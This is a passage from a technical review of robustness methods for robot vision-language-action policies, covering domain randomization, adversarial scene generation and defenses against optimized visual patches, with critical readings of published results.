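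If this is right, it would be the best evidence so far that broad visual variation protects a robot against a targeted patch. The resemblance to an arm is suggestive, and Xu and colleagues found it weaker in the patches computed on pi-zero, as they would expect from their explanation. But the three policies differ in much more than their camera data, and any of these other differences could have changed the result. Pi-zero has fewer than half as many parameters as OpenVLA, comes from a different parent model and uses the same kind of gradual noise removal as pi-0.5. A single pi-zero model handled all four LIBERO suites, while the OpenVLA models had a separate version for each.

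The patch from FastWAM reversed the order of the two models, raising the failure rate by 69 points for pi-zero and 47 for OpenVLA-OFT. Even the random patch in that test hurt pi-zero more. If varied camera data gave pi-zero general protection against patches, it should have done better than OpenVLA-OFT here too. The result also counts against the idea that gradual noise removal reliably smooths away a patch's effects.

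The two experiments used different attacks. Xu and colleagues computed the patches on each policy's own encoders and put a separate one into each camera's image, which a single sticker on a table could not do. Liu and colleagues used one patch in a consistent position in the scene, but computed it on a different policy, FastWAM, which may have more in common with pi-zero than with OpenVLA-OFT. The safest reading is that pi-zero's smaller losses depend on the attack, and that nobody has isolated the effect of its camera data. Doing so would require training the same model on two equally large sets of images, only one of which includes wrist-camera views.

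### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have trained a robot policy on randomized scenes and then attacked it with a visible patch optimized against that policy. The nearest result comes from video games, where *Network Randomization* (2019) trained agents on images that first passed through a small network whose random weights changed local features such as colors and textures. It then attacked the agents by slightly altering every pixel in the direction that made their preferred action less likely.

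In a simple version of CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, the attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 100 to 61.5 and the randomized agent's from 100 to 88.0. The benefit nearly disappeared on harder tasks. In a larger version of the game, the ordinary agent lost 19.5% of its score and the randomized agent lost 15.3%, and in a set of three-dimensional mazes they lost 53.6% and 50.0%. The attack took only one step, whereas on CIFAR-10 even ten steps were too few to reveal how little random patches had helped. A stronger attack might therefore have removed the advantage in the simple game too. The CoinRun study also trained a simulated robot arm to lift a block and tested it with unfamiliar tables and floors, but did not report an attack on it.

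Lee and colleagues used textured objects to mislead a policy trained in simulation, but they do not say whether they randomized its training scenes. In simulation, varying the background during the attack did not help the robot, which missed its goal in 86% of runs, compared with 81% in the standard setting. However, this variation was at test time, and the policy might have behaved differently if it had trained on varied backgrounds.

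A direct test for the mug robot could go as follows:

1. Train copies of one policy on the same number of demonstrations. One copy gets unchanged scenes, one gets random textures, lights and distractors, and one gets random patches as well. A copy that trains on optimized patches shows how much protection is possible.
2. Check each copy on new tables and under new lamps. If the randomized copies do no better there than the plain one, the randomization has failed at its ordinary purpose and the rest of the test says little about the method.
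3. Compute new patches against each copy. A patch made for the plain copy might fail on a randomized one merely because their weights differ, as the patches from an unrelated model failed on OpenVLA.
4. Make the attack stronger until the failure rate stops rising, with more steps, more attempts and EOT over the same lights and angles that the robot saw in training.
5. Include a random patch and a plain gray one of the same size as controls, and report the failure rate without any patch.

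The attacker also has to search for a good patch position. Liu and colleagues found that pi-zero succeeded in 24% of trials with the optimized patch under a target object, but in 73% and 77% with the same patch in the two lower corners of the table. With a random patch under the object, it succeeded in 76%. If a test put the optimized patch only in a corner, an undefended policy would seem to resist the attack. The experimenters would have to keep every position they try within the threat model.

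The number of trials needed is manageable in simulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% level of significance, each copy needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)}{0.1^2}\approx 196$$

trials, fewer than the usual 500 per LIBERO suite. The trials should be spread over several independently computed patches, since one unlucky patch could make any policy look robust, and Pang and colleagues averaged over five for each attack.

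Much of the training for such a test has already been done. Xue and colleagues trained door-opening policies that differ only in how much the textures and lighting varied during training, and Kim and colleagues trained two OpenVLA-OFT policies, one with redrawn videos and one without. Both teams tested their policies under ordinary changes, so the remaining step would be to compute an adversarial patch against each policy.

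## Letting an adversary choose the randomized scenes

Random simulator settings mostly produce scenes that a partly trained network already handles, even though the simulator can render a mug half hidden behind a cereal box as easily as one in plain view. Adversarial domain randomization trains an adversary to choose the scene parameters on which the network currently does badly. This search resembles the inner loop of adversarial training, except that it moves boxes and lamps instead of altering pixels.

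Khirodkar and Kitani (2018) developed the method for image recognition in *Adversarial Domain Randomization*. They abbreviate its name to ADR, which can also refer to OpenAI's automatic domain randomization or to active domain randomization. OpenAI's method widens the randomization ranges as the model improves. Active domain randomization looks for settings where a robot's behavior differs most from its behavior in a reference simulation.

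### How the adversary learns

In its simplest form, the adversary is a table with one probability for each combination of scene parameters. The probabilities start out equal, so the first scenes are the same as in plain domain randomization. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw a combination from the table, and render an image with its correct label.
2. Update the learner's weights to reduce its loss on that image.
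3. Draw a second combination and render it too.
4. Measure the learner's loss on the second image. This loss is the adversary's reward.
5. Adjust the table so that combinations with a high reward come up more often.

Step 5 uses REINFORCE, a standard rule from reinforcement learning:

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega+\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(\xi)$$

Here $\pi_\omega(\xi)$ is the probability of choosing the settings $\xi$, and $\omega$ are its parameters. The reward is $r$, the baseline $b$ comes from earlier rewards, and $\eta$ is the step size. If recent losses average 0.4 and a mug behind the cereal box gives a loss of 0.9, the update makes that scene more likely, whereas a loss of 0.1 would make it less likely. The rule needs only the loss, so it works with renderers that can't compute how the image changes when the lamp moves slightly.

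The two networks together pursue the goal

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x_\xi,y_\xi)\big]$$

where $x_\xi$ and $y_\xi$ are the image and label that the simulator produces for settings $\xi$, and $p$ is the adversary's distribution over settings.

An early version of the *VADRA* preprint (Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani, 2018) gives the reward as the negative of the loss, which can confuse a reader who wants to reproduce the method. An adversary that maximized this reward would pick the easiest scenes, contrary to the goal above and to the hard scenes the trained adversary produced. The later version corrects the formula, but its abstract still has the minus sign. In the car-detection experiment, the minus sign is correct in both versions because it applies to the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, which is high when the detector does well.

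### Naming the color of one object

The easiest experiment to follow uses CLEVR, a collection of simple computer-generated objects. Each image contains one object, and the learner has to name its color. The adversary chooses among six colors, three shapes, two materials and seven sizes, which gives

$$6\times3\times2\times7=252$$

settings. (The later version lists only six sizes, which would make 216, but it still reports 252.) Lighting and camera position remain random. The test set consists of 5,000 images of spheres.

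At the start, each setting has a probability of about 0.4%, and two sevenths of the images show objects of the two smallest sizes. Small objects are harder because few pixels show their color, so the adversary soon learns to produce mostly small ones. Khirodkar and colleagues had found that a learner trained only on the two smallest sizes could reach 100% accuracy on the test set, while one trained only on the two largest could not. Training on large objects was therefore mostly a waste of time, and the learner trained on the adversary's scenes did better than one trained on random scenes.

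The adversary also uses its own images in step 3. For a fair comparison, in the early version, the randomly trained learner received as many training images as the other learner and the adversary used together.

Adversarial scene selection suits CLEVR because color looks much the same on small objects as on large ones. A robot that has learned to find distant mugs may well find nearby ones too, but practice in near darkness might not prepare it for glare.

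### Results on real images

Khirodkar and Kitani also ran two experiments that trained on simulated images and tested on real ones. In the first, on Syn2Real, the learner sorts objects into 12 classes, such as car and bus, and the test set contains 55,388 photographs. The adversary chooses only which class appears in each simulated image. In the second, a detector looks for cars in VIRAT, a set of surveillance videos of parking lots. The simulator divides the ground into 45 cells, and the adversary chooses which cells to fill and whether each one gets a car, a person or a distracting shape.

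The table gives percent accuracy for Syn2Real and average precision for VIRAT. Average precision is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cars and false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the total area they cover.

| Simulated images | Syn2Real, random | Syn2Real, adversary | VIRAT, random | VIRAT, adversary |
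|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | – | 20.6 | 31.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 15.3 | 32.1 | 43.8 |
| 25,000 | 10.0 | 18.6 | 43.7 | 56.0 |
| 50,000 | 13.8 | 24.9 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| 100,000 | 23.5 | 31.1 | 75.8 | 88.6 |
| 152,397 | 28.1 | 35.9 | – | – |

In both experiments, training on 50,000 images chosen by the adversary gave slightly better results than training on 100,000 random ones. The Syn2Real scores are low compared with the 87.2% scored by a network trained on real photographs. Guessing among 12 classes would give about 8.3%, so the learner had gained nothing useful from 10,000 random images.

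The 152,397 images in the last row are all that the Syn2Real simulator can produce, so the adversary can't find new scenes and can only change how often the learner sees each class. Accuracy still rose by 7.8 points. The adversary showed more of the classes that the learner confused, such as cars and buses, and fewer plants and trains. Accuracy on trucks rose from 4% to 29%, while accuracy on trains fell from 64% to 59%.

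On VIRAT, the adversary learned to place objects far from the camera or partly out of view. In the early version of the paper, its advantage disappeared with more training images. With 5,000 images per scene, the detector trained on the adversary's scenes outscored the one trained on random scenes in both parking lots, by 97.6 to 96.5 and 94.7 to 88.1. With 10,000, the randomly trained detector scored higher, by 98.9 to 98.2 and 97.6 to 96.4. Khirodkar and colleagues suggest that random sampling had by then produced enough of the hard cases. These scores required an overlap of only 50%, so they can't be compared directly with the later ones, where the adversary was still ahead at 100,000 images. The adversary may mostly help the detector learn from fewer images, in which case its advantage would shrink as the number of images grows.

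### What the error bound covers

Khirodkar and Kitani also give a theoretical argument, which supports plain randomization better than it supports the adversary. It treats each kind of simulated scene as a separate source of data. For a classifier that has learned as well as possible from some mixture of these sources, the error on real images is at most

$$e^*+2\gamma+d$$

The first term, $e^*$, is the lowest error a classifier of the same type could reach on the real images. The second involves $\gamma$, the lowest total error a single classifier could reach on the real and simulated images. This error is large if the simulated images are labeled differently from the real ones. The last term, $d$, measures the difference between the two sets of images that classifiers of this type can detect.

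They then prove that $2\gamma+d$ for an equal mixture of all the sources is at most its average over the individual sources. Suppose three simulated kitchens have values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. An equal mixture has a value of at most 0.3, the average an engineer would get by picking one kitchen at random. The first kitchen alone might still be better than the mixture, but the engineer can't identify the best kitchen without real images.

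The adversary's scenes are another mixture, and the proof doesn't show that they are closer to real scenes than an equal mixture is. If real mugs mostly stand in plain view, a training set full of half-hidden mugs could make $d$ larger. The bound also assumes unlimited data, while the adversary's main claimed advantage is that it needs fewer images. The early version adds a term for limited data, but if each source's weight equals its share of the images, that term depends on the number of images, not their difficulty. The case for the adversary therefore depends on the experiments.

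### An adversary that edits the image

A table of probabilities is slow to train because each rendered scene provides only a single number to learn from. *DeceptionNet* (Zakharov, Kehl and Ilic, 2019) replaced the table with a neural network that edits an existing simulated image. Every edit is differentiable, so the adversary can use the gradient of the loss directly to make the image harder.

The adversary can replace the background, warp the image, add noise and relight the object. Each edit has a limit. For example, the noise may change a pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the brightness of each color in the light must stay between 0.8 and 1. Without such limits, the adversary could learn to output a black image. Training alternates between updating the adversary to raise the loss and updating the learner to lower it, and the learner sees both the original and edited images.

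Zakharov and colleagues compared this with random edits of the same kinds and within the same limits. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the average overlap between predicted and true regions for street scenes, both in percent.

| Task | No edits | Random edits | Adversary's edits | Trained on real or target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on photographic backgrounds | 56.6 | 83.1 | 90.4 | 96.5 |
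| Eleven small objects in clutter | 42.9 | 53.1 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Street scenes | 19.8 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 59.5 |

The gain on the small objects is large, but much of it depended on the adversary's control of lighting. Without that control, its learner reached only 78.7%. The comparison is also imperfect, because the random version drew its backgrounds from standard noise patterns while the adversary could invent its own. The adversary hardly improved estimates of the objects' orientation, which a robot needs to grasp a mug by the handle. The average error was 51.9 degrees, compared with 52.6 for random edits.

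### Finding where a finished system fails

An adversary can also test a network without retraining it. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, looked for a distribution of scenes that fool a given system, because a single failure reveals little about the pattern behind it. Their method, BBGAN, tries many random settings and keeps the 100 on which the system does worst. It then trains a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that learns to imitate a set of examples, to produce more settings like these. A "boosted" version adds the new settings to the pool and repeats the process.

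For the object detector YOLOv3, the settings were eight scene parameters, such as camera distance and light direction. Random scenes fooled the detector 45.7% of the time, averaged over 12 types of object, and scenes from the boosted version fooled it 80.5% of the time. For a racing drone, random tracks of the most complex type caused failure in 16% of tests, compared with 92% for tracks generated by BBGAN and 44% for those from Gaussian process regression, a simpler statistical method. The simpler method did as well as BBGAN on a self-driving system where only three settings varied, so BBGAN's added complexity helped only when there were more settings to search.

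Such a search can also show engineers where a system is weak. In the self-driving tests, weather mattered least, while small changes in the camera's height and tilt made the car fail. Hamdi and colleagues recommend more robust training against this weakness but did not try it. Each driving test took 15 minutes, so the 1,000 random settings alone required 250 hours of simulation.

### Staying near the training scenes

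A robot may never meet the worst scene a simulator can produce. Ren and Majumdar (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, therefore guard against the worst distribution of scenes within a fixed distance of the training distribution. They use the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For example, if the distance between two mugs were the difference in the width of their openings, making half the mugs 1 cm narrower would put the new distribution 0.5 cm from the original.

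In practice, a network called an autoencoder compresses each training environment into a short list of numbers $z_0$ and can turn such a list back into an environment. Starting from $z_0$, the adversary looks for a list $z$ that maximizes

$$C(z)-\lambda\lVert z-z_0\rVert$$

where $C(z)$ is the policy's predicted cost in that environment and $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the original. An environment twice as far away has to raise the cost by twice as much to be worth choosing. A second network predicts the cost, because the simulator provides no gradient. The new environments, such as mugs with smaller openings, join the training set, and the policy trains again.

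In one task, the policy had to swing up a pendulum using images of a landmark from an onboard camera. The adversary first changed the landmark's position and color. After several rounds, it changed only the position and size, because the policy had learned to ignore color. Ren and Majumdar report that adversarial training led to better grasping on a real arm than domain randomization did.

### Choosing the worst disturbance for a VLA

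Most VLAs learn from recorded demonstrations, so the trainer often has no simulator in which to rearrange the scene. *RobustVLA* gives the adversary a fixed list of disturbances to apply to the recordings, such as dead pixels, a rotated image or a reworded instruction. At each training step $n$, it picks the disturbance $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ is how much the disturbance has recently raised the loss and $n_i$ is how often the adversary has picked it. This is a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The second term favors neglected disturbances. After 1,000 steps with $\alpha=1$, it adds 0.83 for one picked 10 times and only 0.12 for one picked 500 times. (The pseudocode updates the bandit with the negative of the loss, so it contains the same kind of sign error as the early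 preprint on scene parameters.)

PGD then adds faint noise to the disturbed image, and a separate PGD loop perturbs the demonstrated actions. The training objective keeps the clean loss, as TRADES does, but its added terms compare the model's output under disturbance with the correct action instead of with the model's own clean output.

The test used LIBERO with 17 disturbances. The next table groups them and gives pi-zero's average success rate in percent. BYOVLA is an earlier defense that finds distracting regions of the image while the robot runs and paints over them. "Random choice" means training on random disturbances, as in domain randomization.

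| Disturbance | Pi-zero | Random choice | BYOVLA | Full method without bandit | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image (6 types) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8 | 67.2 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| Instruction (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 81.8 | 78.4 | 88.5 |
| Robot's actions (5) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

Random choice helped with faulty camera images but made the policy worse at handling altered surroundings and instructions, which canceled the benefit. The last two columns differ only in the bandit, which added 14 points for camera images, 10 for instructions, and nothing for disturbed actions, which it does not choose. Success without disturbance fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. On OpenVLA, the average rose from 34.4% to 47.6%, compared with 37.2% for BYOVLA.

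These gains apply mainly to disturbances the policy was trained on. Within the surroundings group, success rose only from 94.3% to 95.6% under changed lighting and from 93.1% to 94.2% with extra objects, because pi-zero already handled both well. The gains were larger on a real arm with few demonstrations. In one task, pi-zero succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials after 25 demonstrations and 65% after 100, while the new method reached 92.5% after 25.

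### Setting the difficulty by hand

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, also train on a list of disturbances, but they set the order and difficulty in advance instead of using an adversary. The model trains first on corrupted instructions and then on corrupted images, and each part moves from mild to severe. A final stage uses only clean data, to restore any precision the model lost. The team argues that training on everything at once pulls the weights in conflicting directions, because the model has to use fine detail in clean images but ignore much of it in corrupted ones.

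They tested 28 disturbances on LIBERO, some of which they left out of training. The figures are OpenVLA's success rates in percent.

| Training | Text, practiced | Text, new | Images, practiced | Images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Everything at once | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Stages without increasing difficulty | 62.6 | 51.9 | 46.1 | 64.4 |
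| Stages without the clean one | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
| All stages | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

The method works much better for text than for images. Success with image disturbances seen in training rose by only about 4 points, nearly the same as with everything at once, and success with new ones did not improve. On pi-zero, the average gain for image disturbances seen in training was about 6 points, and almost half of that came from shifted images alone.

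Xie and colleagues compared their staged training with *RobustVLA* on five disturbances and report higher success on all but heavy random noise. Under that noise, OpenVLA succeeded 1.0% of the time after staged training and 60.9% after *RobustVLA* training. The *RobustVLA* figures match those in its own paper to the decimal, so the two sets of tests may have differed in ways that affect the comparison. The noise result still illustrates a general problem with fixed lists of disturbances. The same type of model succeeded 65% of the time in the team's own, milder noise test, so including noise on the list did not prepare it for much stronger noise.

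### What the adversary cannot reach

These adversaries can change only what somebody has made adjustable. In the mug robot's simulator, an adversary that controls the lamp and the cereal box could find that a low light from the left hides the mug in the box's shadow. It could never produce a sticker, because the simulator has no setting for one. Even Khirodkar and Kitani gave their adversary only a few controls. Lighting was random in all three of their experiments, so the adversary could not have searched for bad light.

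An engineer could add a sticker to the simulator and make each of its 7,500 color values a scene parameter. A table with one entry per combination would then be impossible to store. The adversary could keep a separate distribution for each value, but with REINFORCE it would still get only one loss per rendered scene, which gives little indication of which values mattered. PGD uses a gradient for every value at once. To find an optimized patch efficiently, the adversary would need a renderer that passes gradients back to the sticker. The method would then amount to adversarial training against a patch in randomized scenes.

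The background editor in *DeceptionNet* comes closest to an adversarial patch, since it uses gradients to generate the whole background pixel by pixel. But it produces a new background for every image, whereas a printed sticker has to stay the same. Neither Zakharov and colleagues nor the two VLA studies tested a trained network against an optimized patch. Xie and colleagues included patches of random noise in training, and OpenVLA's success rate with such a patch in view rose from 50.3% to 57.8%. Earlier results on image classifiers give little reason to expect this gain to carry over to an optimized patch.

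### Impossible scenes and collapse

A mug completely hidden behind a cereal box produces a very high loss because the simulator still labels its position, which no network could work out from the pixels. According to Muratore and colleagues, most domain randomization methods can't guarantee physically plausible scenes. An occasional impossible scene wastes only a little computing time under random sampling, but an adversary rewarded for high loss will keep generating such scenes.

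Suppose a dim scene has a loss of 0.8 that training would reduce to 0.2, and a scene with a hidden mug has a loss of 0.9 that training cannot reduce. An adversary that picks the scene with the highest loss will keep choosing the hidden mug, so the learner gets little practice with the dim scene, where it could improve. Strange appearance alone is less of a problem. Muratore and colleagues note that color patterns never found on real objects have made object detectors more robust.

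The adversary's goal also pushes it toward a few scenes, even when all the scenes are possible. For a fixed learner, the average loss is highest when all the probability is on the single worst setting. An adversary that reached this maximum would train the learner on one kind of scene until the learner improved, then switch to another, and the learner might forget the first.

Several of the methods partly protect against this. The bandit's second term makes it return to neglected disturbances, and Ren and Majumdar keep the old environments in the training set when they add new ones. Hamdi and colleagues check that the generated settings vary and are not just copies of the examples. If unlabeled real images are available, Khirodkar and Kitani discourage unrealistic scenes by training a second network to tell real images from simulated ones and giving the adversary an extra reward for scenes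 the network classifies as real. The VIRAT score rose from 88.6 to 93.6 when they used 5,000 unlabeled frames from the parking lots and also trained the detector to produce similar features for real and simulated images.

For the mug robot, the engineer could have the simulator count the mug's visible pixels and discard any scene with too few. Drawing half of each batch at random would keep ordinary scenes in the training data whatever the adversary chose.

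## What worst-case training protects against, and what it misses

If the adversary can only move lamps and boxes, the training images never include an adversarial patch, such as a sticker. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder on images containing a patch, which they kept optimizing as the encoder changed. They left the rest of the policy unchanged.

### Retraining the visual encoder

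The method uses two copies of the encoder. One copy, $E_0$, stays frozen. The other, $E$, learns to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\alpha\,\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(x\oplus\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $x$ is a camera image and $x\oplus\delta$ is the same image with the patch. The first term keeps the features of an untouched image close to their old values, which the language model already knows how to use. The second term pulls the features of the patched image toward those of the same image without the patch. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the two terms count equally. Neither term involves the correct action.

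The patch starts as random values. Each round changes it by one step, of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, in a direction that disturbs the encoder's features and their match with the instruction, and then updates the encoder's weights. The patch resets to random values every 1,000 rounds, which exposes the encoder to many patches at every stage between noise and a finished attack. Without these resets, the encoder might learn to ignore just one particular pattern.

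The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in percent. The last two rows use attacks by Wang and colleagues (2024), which the retraining did not include.

| Patch | Before, average | After, Spatial | After, Object | After, Goal | After, Long | After, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 49.0 | 26.8 |
| Random | 46.7 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 50.2 | 27.2 |
| Optimized to disturb the encoder | 100.0 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 91.2 | 65.8 |
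| Optimized for the largest action error | 97.4 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 91.6 | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| Optimized for the wrong direction | 97.4 | 46.6 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 86.7 | 61.4 |

(Xu and colleagues' text puts the drop under random patches at 21.5 points, but their table gives about 20.)

After retraining, a random patch made almost no difference. Optimized patches, including the kind the encoder had trained on, still caused failure in about two thirds of trials. On the Long suite, the robot completed 51% of its tasks without a patch and 9% with one.

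The result for random patches is less surprising given that every cycle of 1,000 rounds begins with a random patch, so the encoder was trained on random patches as well as optimized ones. Xu and colleagues did not retrain a copy on random patches alone, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from optimizing the patches.

The remaining failures may have to do with how short the search was in training. Each patch was optimized for at most 1,000 steps before being reset, while the attack could run for 50,000. Rao and colleagues' image classifiers also lost much of their protection when the attack ran longer than the search used in training. Another weakness, according to Xu and colleagues, is that the patch sometimes covers an important object, such as a mug. The loss then trains the encoder to produce the features of an object that is hidden from view.

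The paper does not report whether its evaluation used new patches computed against the retrained encoder. If it reused the old ones, an adaptive attack would probably raise the failure rate above 65.8%.

### A new attack and a defense built around it

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, attacked the retrained encoder with a different kind of patch. It draws OpenVLA's attention to itself as the model chooses an action, and disturbs the image features and their match with the instruction. They optimized the patch with EOT over random positions, angles, sizes and lighting.

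The patch made the original OpenVLA fail every trial. With Xu and colleagues' defense, the average failure rate was still 96.6%. On pi-zero, the patch caused a failure rate of about 63%, compared with 46% for Xu and colleagues' patches.

Zhang and colleagues' own defense also retrains only the visual encoder. A frozen "teacher" model receives the clean image and a "student" receives the disturbed one. The loss has three parts:

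- The student's features should point in the same direction as the teacher's.
- When the model produces an action, the student's attention should fall on the same regions as the teacher's. This part has the largest weight.
- Regions that look alike to the teacher should look alike to the student. This counts mostly for regions that the instruction refers to, such as the mug.

Zhang and colleagues tested this defense with an adaptive attack, optimizing the patch again for the defended model. The average failure rate was 28.6%, only 5 points above the rate without a patch. Without the attention part of the loss, failure on the Spatial suite under attack rose from 17.0% to 87.5%. Without the part that anchors the features, the policy failed 31.6% of Spatial tasks even with no patch in view, about twice as many as before.

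They also printed a patch and tested it on a real arm, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Condition | Pick and place | Open a drawer | Stack objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, undefended | 79.0 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Patch, undefended | 32.0 | 23.0 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Patch, Xu and colleagues' defense | 51.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 40.7 |
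| Patch, new defense | 74.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 65.0 |

These are the best results so far for a VLA trained against patches, but the same team designed both the attack and the winning defense. The attack works mainly by diverting the model's attention, which the defense mainly holds in place. A patch optimized against the defended model for another goal, such as maximizing action error, might do better. Zhang and colleagues tested patches with other goals but mention re-optimizing only their own, and they leave adaptive attacks by other teams to future work.

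The comparison with the older defense also has gaps. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they re-optimized the patch against it. If they did not, the result is still bad for the older defense, because a patch made for another version of the model caused 96.6% failure. They also do not specify which patches they used to train their own encoder. If those patches came from the new attack, their encoder was trained on the attack used in the test and the older one was not. Their other failure rates for the older defense are identical to the averages Xu and colleagues published, so Zhang and colleagues may have run only the new attack themselves.

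On the real arm, all three models faced the same printed patch, so the 65.0% success rate doesn't measure performance against an attacker who adapts to the defense. The team also reports no success rate with a random printed patch, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 72.0% to 23.0% came from optimizing the patch.

A retrained model can withstand a renewed attack, as Shi and colleagues' hardened walking controller did. For stickers, the evidence comes from one team, Zhang and colleagues, who tested their own defense on OpenVLA. They did not defend pi-zero, because its actions come from a different kind of decoder and they would first have had to find the matching attention inside it.

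### Training on the wrong kind of change

Much of the research on adversarial training concerns faint changes to the whole image. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tests whether this training helps against attacks that someone could print. It simulates the attacks digitally instead of photographing printed ones, which makes the attacker somewhat stronger than a real one.

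One attack added patterned eyeglass frames to photographs of ten people to fool a face-recognition network. Every network trained against faint changes was less than 40% accurate under strong versions of this attack. The most resistant of them recognized fewer than 70% of the faces even without an attack, compared with about 99% for an ordinary network. The accuracy of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, often fell to nearly zero.

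On 40 images of stop signs with small stickers, the ordinary network was right 25% of the time, the network trained on faint changes 42.5%, and the smoothed network 62.5%.

Adversarial training protected the face network, but against the wrong kind of change. With faint changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 0% for the ordinary one.

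Wu and colleagues then trained against an attack that more closely resembles a sticker. For each training image, they slid a gray rectangle across the picture to find where it raised the loss most, then ran PGD on the pixels inside it. Accuracy on the stop signs rose to 90.5%. The next table gives accuracy in percent on faces with a square adversarial patch. The training rectangle covered about 10% of the image.

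| Area of the patch | Ordinary training | Trained on faint changes | Randomized smoothing | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 94.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| 5% | 80.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 98.7 |
| 10% | 41.2 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 97.8 |
| 15% | 19.4 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 97.2 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 23.5 | 24.7 | 81.2 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 24.2 |

With a patch covering 5% of the image, the size in the mug robot's threat model, training on faint changes was worse than no defense. Smoothing with less noise did better than the version in the table but only matched the ordinary network at that patch size. On traffic signs, training on faint changes did help, raising accuracy under a 5% patch from 75.9% to 86.9%, but training on rectangles raised it to 90.7%. On faces, rectangle training lost most of its benefit once the patch covered a quarter of the image.

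A linear score shows how a network can resist faint changes and still be helpless against a patch. Let the score be $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to 1. A faint change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel can lower the score by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\epsilon$$

wherever the weights are. A patch covering a region $P$ can lower it by as much as

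$$\sum_{i\in P}|w_i|$$

which depends entirely on how much weight lies under the patch. If the weights are spread evenly, a patch over 5% of the image lowers the score by at most 0.05. If they all lie in that 5%, it can lower the score by 1. With $\epsilon=8/255$, the faint change takes away about 0.03 in both cases, so training on faint changes gives the network no reason to spread its weights out. It may even do the opposite. In the earlier three-pixel example, such training shrank the weights on weak cues, which leaves the network relying on fewer, stronger ones that a sticker can cover. This could be why the face network did worse after training, although Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

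### Ordinary changes to the image

A robot trained to resist adversarial stickers must also be able to find a mug in evening light. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained agents that play Atari video games from screen pixels. The adversarial training methods were SA-DDQN and RADIAL, which both guard against faint changes to the image. Korkmaz then altered the screen in ways that required no knowledge of the agent. The table shows the percentage of its score each agent lost in the game BankHeist, where 100 means falling to the lowest possible score.

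| Change | Size | Ordinary agent | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Pixel values × 1.2, plus 40 | 97.1 | 88.1 | 95.9 |
| Blur | Median of a 5 × 5 window | 98.3 | 0.3 | 98.5 |
| Rotation | 1.4 degrees | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Shift | 1 pixel in each direction | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Perspective | Corners move by at most 1 pixel | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression artifacts | – | 98.4 | 96.0 | 100 |

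At these sizes, nearly every agent's performance collapsed, so the table does not show that adversarial training made agents less robust. Blur barely affected SA-DDQN. In Pong, with rotation of 3 degrees and shifts of up to 2 pixels, the adversarially trained agents also did a little better than the ordinary agent under blur, but no better under the other changes.

Korkmaz's argument relies on smaller changes. When brightness rose by between 3.1 and 20, adversarially trained agents lost almost all of their score, while the ordinary agent lost almost none. A rise of 20 is about 8% of the usual pixel range, much less than the difference between a kitchen at noon and the same kitchen under a lamp.

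The proposed explanation is that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine-grained patterns. Training against them teaches the network to tolerate changes in fine detail and can make it more sensitive to broad changes, such as a brighter screen. This fits both the blur result and Ford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training hurt image classifiers in fog and under strong changes in contrast. It doesn't explain why adversarial training gave no protection against rotations or shifts, which Korkmaz counts among the changes to fine detail.

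These agents had also trained on screens that never varied, so a one-pixel shift was enough to ruin even the ordinary agent's performance. A robot trained with domain randomization would tolerate small shifts better to begin with, but Korkmaz did not test how adversarial training affects a network trained that way.

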